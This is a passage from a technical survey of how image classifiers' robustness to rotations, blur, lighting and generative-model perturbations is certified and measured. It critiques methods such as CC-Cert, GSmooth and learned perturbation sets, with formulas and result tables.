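| Gaussian blur, θ_g up to 9 | ordinary | 1.0% | 18.1% | 3.4% |
| | adversarial | 3.7% | 42.9% | 18.8% |

For rotation, the ordinary network answers correctly on 76.8% of random draws, but only 32.0% of images pass at 5% tolerance, and 30.3% pass at a confidence of 1 − 10⁻³⁰. If the network is almost always correct on the certified images, it must be correct on roughly two thirds of random draws, on average, for the other 68%. Its average failure rate on those images is then about one third, far above the 5% tolerance.

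Certified accuracy can be higher or lower than grid accuracy. A single failure on the grid rejects an image, while PRoA allows a few percent of failures, which explains why the ordinary network's certified accuracy for rotation is higher than its grid accuracy. The half-gap test lowers certified accuracy, which may be why the adversarially trained network's certified accuracy is slightly below its grid accuracy.

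Adversarial training made the network worse on rotation, translation and brightness, but much better on blur. So resistance to small pixel changes may help with one natural transformation and hurt with another. A single robustness figure would not show this difference.

The hue and saturation results warrant more caution. For hue, the adversarially trained network has a grid accuracy of 57.6% and a random accuracy of 55.1%, which is very unlikely if both evaluations cover the same range. The results section lists hue shifts of up to 90 degrees and saturation changes of up to 30%, but the appendix lists limits of 60 degrees and 50%.

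Zhang and colleagues also tested four ImageNet classifiers on 500 images. Under rotations of up to 30 degrees, PRoA certified 57.8% of images for a ResNet-50 variant at 99.99% confidence. The paper describes this figure as the share of images with a failure probability above 5%, but by its own definition, it is the share with a failure probability below 5%.

The ranking of the four networks depended on the transformation. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, a vision transformer had the lowest certified share for rotation, 41% compared with 54% for the ResNet-50 variant. It had the highest share for blur, 30% compared with 17%. Certification took about 4 to 71 seconds per image on a desktop computer, depending on the network and transformation.

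### CC-Cert's bound for rare failures

In *CC-Cert*, Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2021) target much smaller failure probabilities, down to 10⁻¹⁰. They use the same half-gap d but record the size Z of the largest change in any class probability, not just whether it exceeds d. If Z stays well below d over many draws, that is some evidence that label changes are rare.

The method turns this evidence into a number with the Chernoff–Cramér bound. For any positive t,

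P(Z ≥ d) ≤ E[exp(tZ)] / exp(td).

A large t penalizes large shifts heavily. The algorithm tries 500 values of t and keeps the smallest bound. The true expectation on the right is unknown, so the algorithm estimates it by averaging over 200 random transformations. This average may be too low, which would make the bound too optimistic, so the algorithm repeats the calculation 30 times, keeps the largest result and divides it by 0.9.

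Pautov and colleagues prove that their estimate of the Chernoff–Cramér bound has a probability of less than (1/3)^30, or about 5 in 10^15, of being below the true value. They assume that exp(tZ) has a distribution with a long upper tail and a standard deviation about as large as its mean. If the standard deviation is ten times the mean, the probability could be as high as 55%, so the guarantee is almost worthless.

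Sudden, rare failures violate the second assumption. A classifier's outputs might barely move in 9,999 draws out of 10,000 and change completely in the other one. The algorithm uses 6,000 draws in total, and the chance that all of them miss the failure is about 55%. In that case, the computed bound would be close to zero, and the image would pass even at a threshold of 10⁻¹⁰, although its failure probability is a million times higher. The proof also treats t as fixed, whereas the algorithm chooses it after seeing the draws.

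The Clopper–Pearson interval, a classical confidence interval for a proportion, avoids these assumptions. But it is based only on how many draws fail, and Pautov and colleagues note that it needs at least 10,000 draws to support a failure probability of 10⁻⁴. Their method certifies more images with fewer draws because it makes an assumption about the shape of the tail. For thresholds such as 10⁻¹⁰, most of the certainty comes from that assumption rather than from the sample.

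CC-Cert's results on 500 CIFAR-10 images look plausible at moderate thresholds. For rotations within 10 degrees, a network with ordinary training classified 73.4% of images correctly at all 20 tested settings. CC-Cert certified 71.0% at a threshold of 10⁻⁴ and 64.6% at 10⁻¹⁰. The gap was wider for contrast changes, where the network classified 91.6% of images correctly at every tested setting but CC-Cert certified only 69.6% at 10⁻⁴. The half-gap test may explain part of this, since a contrast change can shift the probabilities a lot without changing the label.

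The same network was robust to all the tested contrast settings on 91.6% of images and to all the brightness settings on 58.4%, but it was not robust to every combination of the two on any image. Measuring each transformation separately can greatly overstate robustness when several affect a camera's images at once.

### Random sampling that certifies a worst case

Randomized smoothing also samples random transformations, but it certifies worst-case robustness. Zhao warns against confusing it with probabilistic robustness, because a result that uses random sampling isn't necessarily a probabilistic robustness score.

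Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, replace the original classifier f with a smoothed classifier

G(x) = E[ f(T(x, t)) ], with t drawn from a chosen distribution.

G averages the class probabilities over many transformed copies of the input and then picks the highest. Because neighboring inputs have largely overlapping sets of copies, the average can change only gradually, and this yields a radius within which the label cannot change. For image translation with normally distributed shifts of standard deviation σ, the radius is

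R = (σ/2)[Ψ(p_A) − Ψ(p_B)],

where p_A is a lower bound on the average probability of the top class, p_B is an upper bound for the runner-up, and Ψ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 5 pixels, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 6.4 pixels. The smoothed classifier then gives the same label for every shift of up to 6.4 pixels, including the worst one. Here the distribution of t is a design choice, and it does not have to match how often shifts occur in use.

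This formula works because two shifts in a row combine into one shift. Two pixelations, or two zoom blurs, do not combine this way. Hao and colleagues train a network to imitate such a transformation and add noise inside the network, which makes the mathematics tractable. They then reduce the certified radius to allow for imitation errors.

On CIFAR-10, their smoothed classifier was correct and certified on 65.6% of images for all rotations within 10 degrees, 45.3% for pixelation and 25.0% for defocus blur. The rotation figure is close to CC-Cert's 71.0%, even though it covers every angle instead of nearly all of them. But the networks differ, and the smoothed figure describes the averaged classifier, not the original. The guarantee also requires running the network on many copies of every image, which Pautov and colleagues consider a major drawback.

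Averaging can greatly improve resistance to attack, but the gain depends on the transformation. When Hao and colleagues searched for the most harmful Gaussian blur, the smoothed classifier kept 68.1% accuracy, compared with 3.4% for an ordinary network. Under rotation, the smoothed classifier's accuracy was 68.4% and the ordinary network's was 65.4%.

### Newer work on geometric changes

Much recent research on geometric changes also concerns the worst case. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) presents Super-DeepG, a tool from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. It uses graphics processors to prove that no rotation, scaling, shearing or translation within a given range changes a network's prediction. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) extends such proofs to changes of camera viewpoint, which an affine matrix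 cannot fully describe. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses text prompts to define the change and computes intervals over which the model's prediction stays the same.

*Alias-Free ViT* (2025) points out that many tests wrap an image around when shifting it, so that whatever leaves on the right reappears on the left. It uses a more realistic test that moves the cropping window to imitate a small camera movement, and a second test that shifts the image by sixths of a pixel. In both tests, a vision transformer built to be insensitive to shifts had higher worst-case accuracy than several ordinary ones.

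Such gains may not carry over to other transformations. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) describes networks that were successfully redesigned to withstand translation, but the redesign brought no significant improvement under rotation or scaling. All the networks tested lost accuracy roughly linearly as the rotation angle grew from 0 to 20 degrees, so each network's average accuracy over angles drawn uniformly from that range is about its accuracy at 10 degrees.

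## Random perturbation in the latent space of a generative model

A simple formula can rotate a photograph, but no simple formula can turn a photographed face toward the camera or rearrange a photographed bedroom. A generative model, a network trained to produce new images like those in its training set, can learn such changes from examples. Its generator turns a latent vector, often a list of a few hundred numbers, into an image. The latent space is the space of these vectors. Nearby vectors usually produce similar images, which may differ in pose, lighting or background. An evaluator can therefore perturb a latent vector at random and use the resulting images as a neighborhood.

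### Encoding, perturbing and decoding

*Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models* (Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis, 2020) defines a score of this kind for a single photograph x.

1. Encode x as a latent vector z.
2. Add random noise to z and rescale the result to get a new vector z′.
3. Decode z′ into an image with the generator.
4. Run the classifier on that image and check the label.

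The share of correct answers over many repetitions estimates local latent noise accuracy, a probabilistic robustness score in which the parameter t is the noise and the map T encodes the input, perturbs its latent code and decodes the result.

How the evaluator encodes the photograph depends on the model. A generative autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder that are trained together, so encoding takes a single pass. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of a generator and a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. It has no encoder, so the evaluator has to train one or search for a latent vector from which the generator produces an image resembling the photograph.

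Buzhinsky and colleagues trained a separate generative model for each class. They count every image from the "church" model as a church, however far the noise moves the latent vector, so they are assuming that the generator preserves the label.

### Why the noise rule has a denominator

Generators usually train on latent vectors drawn from a standard normal distribution. With 511 coordinates, such a vector has a typical length of √511, or about 22.6, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7. Adding a second standard normal vector raises the typical length to √1,022, or about 32, which is 13 standard deviations above the usual length. The generator was not trained on vectors this long, so the classifier might fail because the generator has produced a bad image.

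Buzhinsky and colleagues avoid this with the rule

z′ = (z + εn) / √(1 + ε²),

where n is a standard normal vector and ε sets the strength of the noise. Each coordinate of z + εn has variance 1 + ε², and the denominator brings this back to 1. At ε = 1, the rule shrinks z from 22.6 to about 16 and adds noise with a length of about 16. The two parts are nearly perpendicular, so the new vector has a length of about 22.6 again.

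With ε = 0, the rule returns z. With a very large ε, almost nothing of z remains, and the generator produces an unrelated image of the same class. The neighborhood has no boundary, because normal noise can produce any latent vector, and ε changes only how likely each vector is.

For one photograph at ε = 0.5, a classifier with ordinary training scored 82.5%, and one trained on noisy images scored 92.0%. The first classifier mislabeled the decoded image without noise but labeled most of the noisy versions correctly, so its score is an average over the neighborhood of a misclassified image.

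### Why the average score equals accuracy

The rule has a consequence for anyone who averages the score over many images. If z is standard normal, then so is z′, for every value of ε. The perturbed images therefore have exactly the same distribution as freshly generated ones, and the average score is

E[S(z)] = P[ h(D(z′)) = y ] = P[ h(D(z)) = y ],

where D is the generator for class y. The last expression is the classifier's accuracy on generated images. A classifier that gets 98% of them right has an average score of 98% under faint noise and under overwhelming noise. Image corruptions can lower the average because they produce images unlike the original ones, which this rule is designed to avoid.

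The scores of individual images change with ε, and so does the share of images that pass at a given tolerance. Suppose a classifier fails whenever a particular latent coordinate exceeds 2.05, which happens for 2% of images. With a tolerance of 5%, the results are as follows.

| Noise strength ε | Average score | Share of images that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 98.0% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 95.6% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 93.0% |
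| 1 | 98% | 89.6% |
| 3 | 98% | 94.1% |
| 10 | 98% | over 99.9% |

Moderate noise pushes some correctly classified images over the boundary often enough to fail the test. At ε = 10, the noise has replaced nearly every image with a random one, so almost all scores are close to 98% and almost all images pass. A high pass rate at large ε therefore reflects only accuracy, so the useful values of ε are the moderate ones.

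For real photographs, the equality holds only if their encoded vectors also follow the standard normal distribution. Buzhinsky and colleagues' results suggest that this can fail. On LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, all five of their classifiers were more accurate on generated images than on reconstructions (photographs encoded and decoded without noise), by 1.7 to 5.4 percentage points. As ε grows, the average score of real photographs moves from the accuracy on reconstructions towards the accuracy on generated images. For a classifier trained on noisy images, it would rise from 92.1% to 97.5%, so the classifier would score best under the strongest noise.

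### Latent robustness and accuracy in experiments

Most of the experiments by Buzhinsky and colleagues measured worst-case robustness in the latent space. They shrank the latent vector as the noise rule does, then followed the gradient to find the smallest change that made the classifier fail. They did this for handwritten digits (MNIST), the gender label of face photographs (CelebA), and bedrooms and churches (LSUN). For each dataset, they trained five small networks with about 300,000 parameters each.

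The table gives their results for CelebA. Each distance is the average size of the smallest harmful change, expressed as the root mean square over all pixel values or latent coordinates.

| Training (2020) | Accuracy on clean images | Smallest pixel change | Smallest latent change (ε = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over the data | 95.0% | 0.0037 | 0.0801 |
| Ordinary | 97.5% | 0.0041 | 0.0972 |
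| Ordinary augmentation | 96.5% | 0.0033 | 0.0914 |
| Noisy images | 96.8% | 0.0143 | 0.0957 |
| Augmentation and noise | 94.7% | 0.0135 | 0.0828 |

Training on noisy images made the network more than three times as robust to pixel changes but did not improve its latent robustness. The network with the highest accuracy also had the highest latent robustness, and the same was true on LSUN. On these two datasets, Buzhinsky and colleagues found either no association or a negative one between pixel and latent robustness, but on MNIST the two kinds of robustness were correlated.

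The team later trained fifteen classifiers per dataset. Latent robustness was again associated with clean accuracy, but the evidence on its relationship with pixel robustness became inconclusive. Pixel robustness had a small positive correlation with the average latent distance and a negative one with the share of images that withstood a fixed latent change. A test of five pretrained ImageNet classifiers, too few to be conclusive, found a positive correlation between pixel and latent robustness, although the only robustly trained network among them was not very different from the others in latent robustness.

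Random noise is also much less harmful than the worst-case change in the latent space. At ε = 0.5, the noise has a root mean square of 0.45 per coordinate, more than four times the smallest harmful change in the table, but Buzhinsky and colleagues found that using noise to search for failures was very inefficient.

They warn that their search may miss the smallest harmful change, which would overstate robustness and could rank the classifiers incorrectly. The results also depend on the quality of the generative models. Random images from the LSUN models had visible flaws, and the LSUN validation set had only 600 photographs. The face and scene models were trained on vectors of fixed length rather than normally distributed ones, but the two are very similar in 511 dimensions.

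### A ceiling on latent robustness

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, proved a limit that helps explain the link with accuracy. They consider a single generator that makes images of every class from standard normal latent vectors. A classifier divides the latent space into regions, one for each label. If no region holds more than half of the probability, the share of latent vectors within a distance r of a different label is at least

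1 − √(π/2) · exp(−r²/2).

At r = 2, this share is 83%. The formula does not contain the number of dimensions, but the typical length of a latent vector grows with that number. With 511 coordinates, a change of length 2 is about 9% of the typical length but is enough to change the label of most images, whichever classifier the evaluator uses.

The bound carries over to the images if the generator is smooth. Suppose moving a latent vector by r never changes the image by more than L times r. Then at least 83% of generated images are within a distance of 2L of another generated image with a different label. If L is small compared with the square root of the number of latent dimensions, this distance is small compared with the typical size of an image.

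The theorem also applies to human judgment, which is another way of assigning labels. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if human vision is robust to small changes, smooth generators with many latent dimensions cannot be accurate models of natural images. This is a problem for latent neighborhoods, because smoothness is one of the main reasons for using them.

The proof relies on the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which also limits how far a typical latent vector can be from the classifier's nearest error. For a given error rate, the average distance is largest when all the errors lie on one side of a flat boundary. At an error rate of 1.8%, this maximum is about 2.1.

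This ceiling can be compared with the distances Buzhinsky and colleagues measured on generated images. On CelebA, the average distances for the five classifiers ranged from 1.25 to 1.55, each 74% to 76% of the ceiling for that classifier's accuracy, so accuracy alone nearly determines latent robustness on this dataset. On LSUN, the distances were 58% to 76% of the ceiling. On MNIST, they were 21% to 33% above it, perhaps because the search began from shrunken vectors and missed some closer errors. The comparison is rough, since it also assumes the same error rate in every class.

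### Changing the layers inside a generator

The generator processes its input, the latent vector, through many layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. In *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020) change these activations directly. Changes in the early layers affect coarse features, such as the shape of a building, while changes in the late layers affect fine ones, such as the texture of its bricks.

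They used BigGAN, a large GAN trained on ImageNet, and searched for the smallest change to its activations that made a classifier assign a randomly chosen wrong label. They scaled the change to each activation by its usual standard deviation. The table gives the average size of the change needed, so a higher number means a more robust classifier. The sizes are comparable only within a column.

| Classifier (2020) | ImageNet accuracy | First six layers (coarse) | Middle six layers | Last six layers (fine) |
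|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.2% | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training (L2) | 57.9% | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training (L-infinity) | 55.5% | 29 | 22 | 102 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 85.2% | 97 | 22 | 24 |

Adversarial training on pixel changes made ResNet-50 far more robust to fine changes but much less robust to coarse ones. Dunn and colleagues suggest that such training teaches a network to ignore texture and so depend more on coarse features. Some of these, such as the background, can be unreliable.

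Lower accuracy could be part of the reason, since the adversarially trained networks were 18 to 21 points less accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50. But EfficientNet-B4 was 9 points more accurate than the ordinary network and needed only slightly larger coarse changes, so accuracy probably doesn't explain the whole difference. On MNIST, adversarial training neither helped nor hurt against coarse changes.

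These are worst-case results. An evaluator could get a probabilistic score from the method by drawing the changes at random, but would have to decide how much noise each layer gets. No simple rule keeps the activations realistic, either. Latent vectors have a known distribution by design, but activations depend on one another, and scaling each one separately ignores those dependencies.

### Exact scores along a path

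An evaluator can calculate the score exactly along a straight line in the latent space when both the generator and the classifier are piecewise linear. Many networks are piecewise linear because they use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network turns a straight line segment into a chain of straight segments, so an algorithm can follow the chain through the generator and the classifier and find every point at which the label changes.

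For example, suppose the classifier is right on the first 62% and last 20% of the path, and wrong in between. If every point on the path is equally likely, its score is 0.82, with no sampling error.

Mirman and colleagues introduced this kind of calculation in 2020 with GenProve, a method that follows the line between the latent vectors of two images. Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, point out several problems with it. To test a classifier on a dog lying down and standing up, the evaluator needs a picture of each pose. The images in between can also change in unintended ways, so a face might change gender as it turns. The path between a digit and a copy rotated by 30 degrees might pass through a 90-degree rotation.

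The GCERT system starts from one image and moves its latent vector in a direction meant to change a single feature. It finds these directions by analyzing how the generated image responds to small latent changes, and keeps only directions at right angles to each other. On high-resolution face photographs, this gave about 35 directions. GCERT also retrains the generator so that images change gradually along the path.

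Yuan and colleagues argue that the resulting path contains every intermediate image and no others. They sampled points on paths for rotation, shifting, scaling and shearing, and the change always stayed within the range set by the two ends. This doesn't establish that the path contains every angle, or that it passes through them at an even rate. The extra training term is also questionable for rotation. It pulls each intermediate image toward the two end images in proportion to its distance from them, but blending an upright digit with a tilted one produces two overlaid digits, not one digit at half the angle.

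The certificate is therefore exact for the images the generator makes along the path, which may not match a camera's view of the same change. It also covers only one line at a time. Yuan and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for an exact result grows polynomially with the network's width for a line, if the number of layers is fixed, but exponentially for a whole region. Sampling is much more practical for noise in all 511 dimensions.

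### Reconstruction error

Decoding an encoded photograph gives an approximation of the original, even without noise, so a low score can mean that the reconstruction has lost details the classifier needs. An evaluator can check for this by also reporting the accuracy at ε = 0, as Buzhinsky and colleagues do. On LSUN, their ordinary classifier correctly classified 98.0% of the photographs and 96.8% of the reconstructions.

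Reconstruction can also make classification easier. Four of the five CelebA classifiers were 0.2 to 1.0 points more accurate on the reconstructions than on the original photographs. This may be because each class has its own generative model. A model trained only on photographs labeled "female" probably makes a borderline face look more typical of that label, which gives the classifier extra information about the correct label.

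Starting from generated images avoids reconstruction, but the score then doesn't apply to any real photograph. The ImageNet test used this approach because no encoder was available for its generator. Another option is a generator that also takes the original photograph as input, like the models in the next section.

### Class drift

If one generator covers several classes, random noise can change the true class of an image. Suppose two equally common classes lie on either side of a flat boundary in the latent space. Under the noise rule, the chance that an image changes class is arctan(ε)/π, which is 15% at ε = 0.5 and 25% at ε = 1. A classifier that labels every image correctly would average only 85% or 75%, because the score counts a prediction as correct only if it matches the original label.

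Separate models for each class solve this problem only if they always produce the right class. BigGAN takes the desired class as an input but does not always produce an image of that class. Dunn and colleagues had five judges vote on each image. They discarded an average of 53 out of 192 unperturbed images (28%) because the majority did not see the intended class. When an unperturbed image passed, the judges voted again on the perturbed version.

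Buzhinsky and colleagues had no such check, and about half of the smallest harmful changes they found on CelebA at ε = 0.5 contained visual artifacts. They also point out that the gender of a person who does not exist is not well defined, so a changed label is not necessarily a mistake.

### Images the generator leaves out

A generator may fail to reproduce some of the variety in its training data. Dunn and colleagues list this among the limits of their method, because GANs are known to drop whole kinds of variation. If a scene generator never produces churches at night, a classifier that fails on all of them can still get a perfect score. Newer generators, such as the diffusion models covered later, may leave out less, but an evaluator still has to check for gaps.

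The LSUN results are consistent with this problem. All five classifiers were more accurate on generated images than on real photographs, by 0.9 to 4.0 points, even though many of the generated images were visibly flawed. The smaller gaps could be due to chance, since there were only 600 validation photographs, but the larger ones suggest that the generated scenes were easier to classify.

The method is also limited by what the generator's training data contains. Yuan and colleagues point out that a generator trained only on faces with closed eyes cannot be used to certify a classifier against the eyes opening. They recommend training the generator further on the missing images, but this works only if the evaluator already knows what is missing.

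## Perturbation models learned from examples of change

A generator trained on ordinary photographs can vary an image in many ways at once, and the evaluator has little control over which ones. An evaluator interested in one kind of change, such as lighting, can instead collect examples of that change and train a model to imitate it. *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) describes such a method.

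### From pairs of images to a neighborhood

The model learns from pairs of images, an original x and a changed version x̃, so nobody has to write a formula for the change. A pair might be two photographs of the same room under different lights.

The model is a conditional variational autoencoder, or CVAE, which has three networks.

1. The encoder takes both images and outputs a normal distribution over latent vectors.
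2. The prior network takes only the original and outputs another normal distribution, with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x) for each latent coordinate.
3. The decoder g takes the original and a latent vector z and outputs a changed image g(z, x).

The decoder receives the original, so z only needs to describe the change. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of x̃ from the encoder's vectors and penalizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior network's. The penalty is necessary because an evaluator with a new photograph has no changed version to encode and must use the prior network instead.

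The neighborhood is everything the decoder produces from a ball of radius ε in the latent space:

N(x) = { g(μ(x) + σ(x)u, x) : ‖u‖ ≤ ε }.

In the score's notation, u is the parameter t and the ball is the set A. Drawing u from a standard normal distribution cut off at radius ε gives a perturbation distribution.

To choose the radius ε, Wong and Kolter measure how far the encoder's mean lies from the prior's mean, in units of the prior's standard deviation, for pairs that the model has not trained on. They set ε to the largest distance, so a single unusual pair can determine it. They prefer a set that is too large to one that is too small because they mainly want to cover everything an attacker might do.

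Reducing the radius makes random draws shorter but nearly equal in length, rather than a mixture of short and long vectors. Their model for CIFAR-10 has about 500 latent coordinates, so a standard normal vector has a length of about 22, and a cutoff at ε = 28 excludes almost no draws. At a cutoff of 10.2, which contains the encoder's means for three quarters of the real corruptions, more than 99.9% of draws would have lengths within 2% of the cutoff.

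### Two tests of a learned neighborhood

Wong and Kolter propose two properties that a learned neighborhood should have. The first, the necessary subset property, is that the neighborhood contains something close to each real change. It holds for a pair (x, x̃) at error δ if some image x′ in N(x) satisfies

d(x′, x̃) ≤ δ,

where d is a distance such as mean squared error. To test this, they search the latent ball for the vector that best reproduces x̃. The remaining distance is the approximation error.

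The second property, sufficient likelihood, is that real changes are probable under the perturbation distribution. It holds at level δ if

E[ p(x̃ | z, x) ] ≥ δ, with z drawn from the truncated prior.

Here p is the density of a normal distribution centered on the decoder's image. Wong and Kolter measure this property by the expected approximation error, which is the average distance between x̃ and a randomly drawn image. A low average distance guarantees a certain likelihood.

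### What the two theorems guarantee

Both theorems assume that training has brought two quantities within stated limits. For a given pair, the average squared reconstruction error over the encoder's distribution is at most e, and the KL divergence in latent coordinate i is at most K_i/2. (The paper's appendix omits the ½, but the proof needs it.) Let r be the radius of a ball that contains probability 1 − α under a standard normal distribution.

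The first theorem concerns the necessary subset property. It states that a latent ball of radius

ε = Br + √(ΣK_i)

contains a vector whose image has a squared error of at most e/(1 − α). The factor B is at least 1 and grows with the largest K_i.

The proof first shows that at least one vector in the central part of the encoder's distribution has an error of at most e/(1 − α), because otherwise the average error would exceed e. It then bounds this vector's distance from the prior's mean. The encoder's mean may be up to √(ΣK_i) from the prior's mean, and its distribution may be up to B times as wide as the prior.

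This is why a poorly fitted model needs a larger radius. If the two distributions coincide, B is 1, every K_i is 0, and a radius of r is enough. Wong and Kolter's model for handwritten digits has 128 latent coordinates and an average KL divergence of 22.2. With α = 5%, r is about 12.5. Even if the divergence is spread evenly over the coordinates, B is about 1.44 and the theorem requires a radius of about 25. Wong and Kolter used 14, which is less than the theorem requires, so the evidence for their model is its measured error.

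The second theorem concerns sufficient likelihood. It states that the expected squared error of an image drawn from the prior, truncated at radius r, is at most

eH / (1 − α),

where H grows exponentially with the K_i and with r. For the digit model, the formula for H gives a number above 10^1000. The theorem links good training to probable real changes, but it doesn't provide a usable limit on the error.

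Both bounds are tightest when e and all the K_i approach zero, but they cannot all do so if the same original has several different changed versions. When every K_i is zero, the latent vector contains no information about x̃, so it cannot determine whether the decoder adds fog or blur. Modeling a varied change therefore requires some divergence.

### What the error measurements mean for random sampling

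The table shows the measured quality of three models. The errors are averages per pixel value. They are comparable only within a row because each row uses different images.

| Change | Radius ε | Approximation error | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, spatial changes | 14 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 28 | 0.005 | 0.029 |
| Indoor scenes, real lighting | 17 | 0.006 | 0.049 |

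The expected error is five to eight times the approximation error. Each neighborhood contains a close match for a typical real change, but a random draw seldom lands near it, so random sampling may need many draws to come near any particular change. A worst-case search can use the close match wherever it lies.

The gap doesn't prove that the distribution is wrong, because a draw that adds fog will be far from a pixelated version of the same photograph even if both are realistic. For a perfect model, the expected squared error would equal the average squared distance between two independent real changes. A worse model that always output the average of all real changes would have half that error, even though it would produce only a single blurry image. Wong and Kolter note that a small gap is not always desirable, but they don't report the distance between real changes, which would show how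 much of the error comes from natural variety.

Learning a spatial change took little data. With one changed version per digit, the approximation error was 0.10, about the same as with unlimited versions. Independent pixel noise was much harder to learn. The best approximation error was 0.25, compared with an expected error of 0.32, so searching the latent ball was hardly better than drawing from it at random.

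### Unreal changes can pass both tests

Neither test shows that a neighborhood excludes unrealistic changes. A set containing every possible image would have zero error on the first test. A model that produced realistic changes half the time and nonsense the other half would lose only half its likelihood on the second test.

Wong and Kolter acknowledge that training does not limit the largest error in the neighborhood. Their example is an error function with one narrow spike. If the spike is 100 high and 0.0002 wide at its base, the average error under a standard normal distribution is only about 0.004. An adversarial search may find the spike and count a failure there, but the spike has a probability of only about 0.00008, so it can hardly affect a probabilistic robustness score. Unreal images distort that score only if they are common, and the spread of errors in the table does not show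 whether they are.

The largest error doesn't help either, because a strong but genuine rotation also differs greatly from the pair's changed image. Neither test checks whether changed images keep their labels. When Wong and Kolter searched the full lighting neighborhood for failures, the model began to generate dark shadows that obscured the objects.

### Training on learned neighborhoods

For the CIFAR-10 experiments, Wong and Kolter used twelve of the blur, weather and digital corruptions at the highest severity. They trained one classifier directly on the corrupted images, one on random draws from the CVAE, and one on the worst changes they found by searching the latent ball. They compared the three classifiers with existing methods.

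| Training (2020) | Clean images | Twelve corruptions | Three unseen corruptions | Worst case, ε = 3.9 | Worst case, ε = 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Adversarial, pixel changes (L2) | 90.8% | 74.4% | 82.8% | 48.1% | 20.6% |
| Corrupted images | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Random CVAE draws | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
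| Worst CVAE changes | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

The column for the twelve corruptions weights each type equally, so it is a probabilistic robustness score for that list. Training on randomly drawn changes raised this score by 2.8 points over training on the corrupted images themselves. Training on the worst changes did not raise it further, but it added 12 points to worst-case accuracy at the larger radius. Random sampling seems to be enough when the aim is a low average failure rate.

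The two worst-case columns favor classifiers trained with the CVAE, because the same model generated the test images. The other columns don't have this problem. No column measures accuracy on random draws from the learned distribution, which a probabilistic robustness score for that neighborhood would require. The paper's text contrasts 66% at ε = 3.9 with 17.8% for training on corrupted images, but its table gives 37.2% at that radius.

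The learned draws helped less with real lighting. The data came from about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions, and the network labeled the material at every pixel. Training under one light gave 37.2% accuracy across different lights. Training on the real photographs under all the lights gave 45.2%, compared with 41.5% for random CVAE draws and 41.7% for the worst CVAE changes. Under attack at the full radius, worst-case training gave 35.4% accuracy, compared with 27.1% for training on the real photographs. The test set had only 30 scenes, but the results suggest that training on real lighting gives better average accuracy than training on learned lighting.

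### Certificates over learned neighborhoods

Randomized smoothing, which averages a classifier's predictions over random changes, also works in the latent space. Wong and Kolter's best smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier was correct and certified on 39.4% of images at ε = 3.9, but they could certify none at ε = 10.2. For lighting, they certified 12.4% of pixels at a radius that covers half of the encoded lighting changes.

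A latent radius covers some corruption types better than others. A ball of radius 5 contains all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression, but leaves out fog, frost, snow, elastic stretching and glass blur. A certificate at radius 3.9 therefore offers little assurance about bad weather, even though that radius covers half of the encoded corruptions. The certificate also applies to the decoder's images, which only approximate the real ones.

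*Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) extended this line of work to formal verification. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) and *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) report on two editions of an annual contest for verification tools that included a related benchmark. The benchmark joins a generator to a digit classifier, and the tools try to prove that no latent vector in a ball leads to a wrong label. The learned change is shearing, which has a simple formula, so the benchmark tests the verification tools more than it tests robustness to natural variation.

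### Learning a change without pairs

Photographing the same street sign in sunshine and in a snowstorm is often impractical. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, need only two separate collections, A with ordinary images and B with changed ones. They train a generator G(x, t) so that a random image from A, combined with a random t, has the same distribution as the images in B:

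P_B = G#(P_A × P_t),

where # means the distribution that results from applying G.

This equation alone doesn't ensure that the sign stays the same. A generator that ignored x and produced a random snowy sign would satisfy it. Robey and colleagues use MUNIT, an image-translation system that separates an image's content from features such as weather and varies only those features. They acknowledge that the results aren't guaranteed to reflect natural conditions. Without pairs, there is also no real changed version of each image to measure an approximation error against.

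The method can still be useful for training. On CURE-TSR, a collection of traffic-sign images with graded weather effects, the generator learned snow from images at levels 0 and 2. The classifier then trained on labeled level 0 images and, at each step, on the hardest of ten random changes to them. At level 5, the heaviest snow, its accuracy was 70.7%. A classifier with ordinary training reached 60.9%, even though it also trained on labeled level 2 images. For haze, the accuracies were 70.1% and 47.5%.

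Robey and colleagues report that training with random sampling generally worked better than using gradients to find the worst change, but in one of their comparisons the gradient method did better on three of the seven shifts, once by only 0.1 points. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents the same approach in a longer treatment of robustness to distribution shifts.

They sample t uniformly from a cube with two or eight coordinates, each between −1 and 1. They call this choice of range "not fundamental" and suggest using a different distribution for t in future work. A probabilistic robustness score computed this way would depend on the default cube, which has no established connection to how often light or heavy snow falls.

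### Frequencies copied from the training collection

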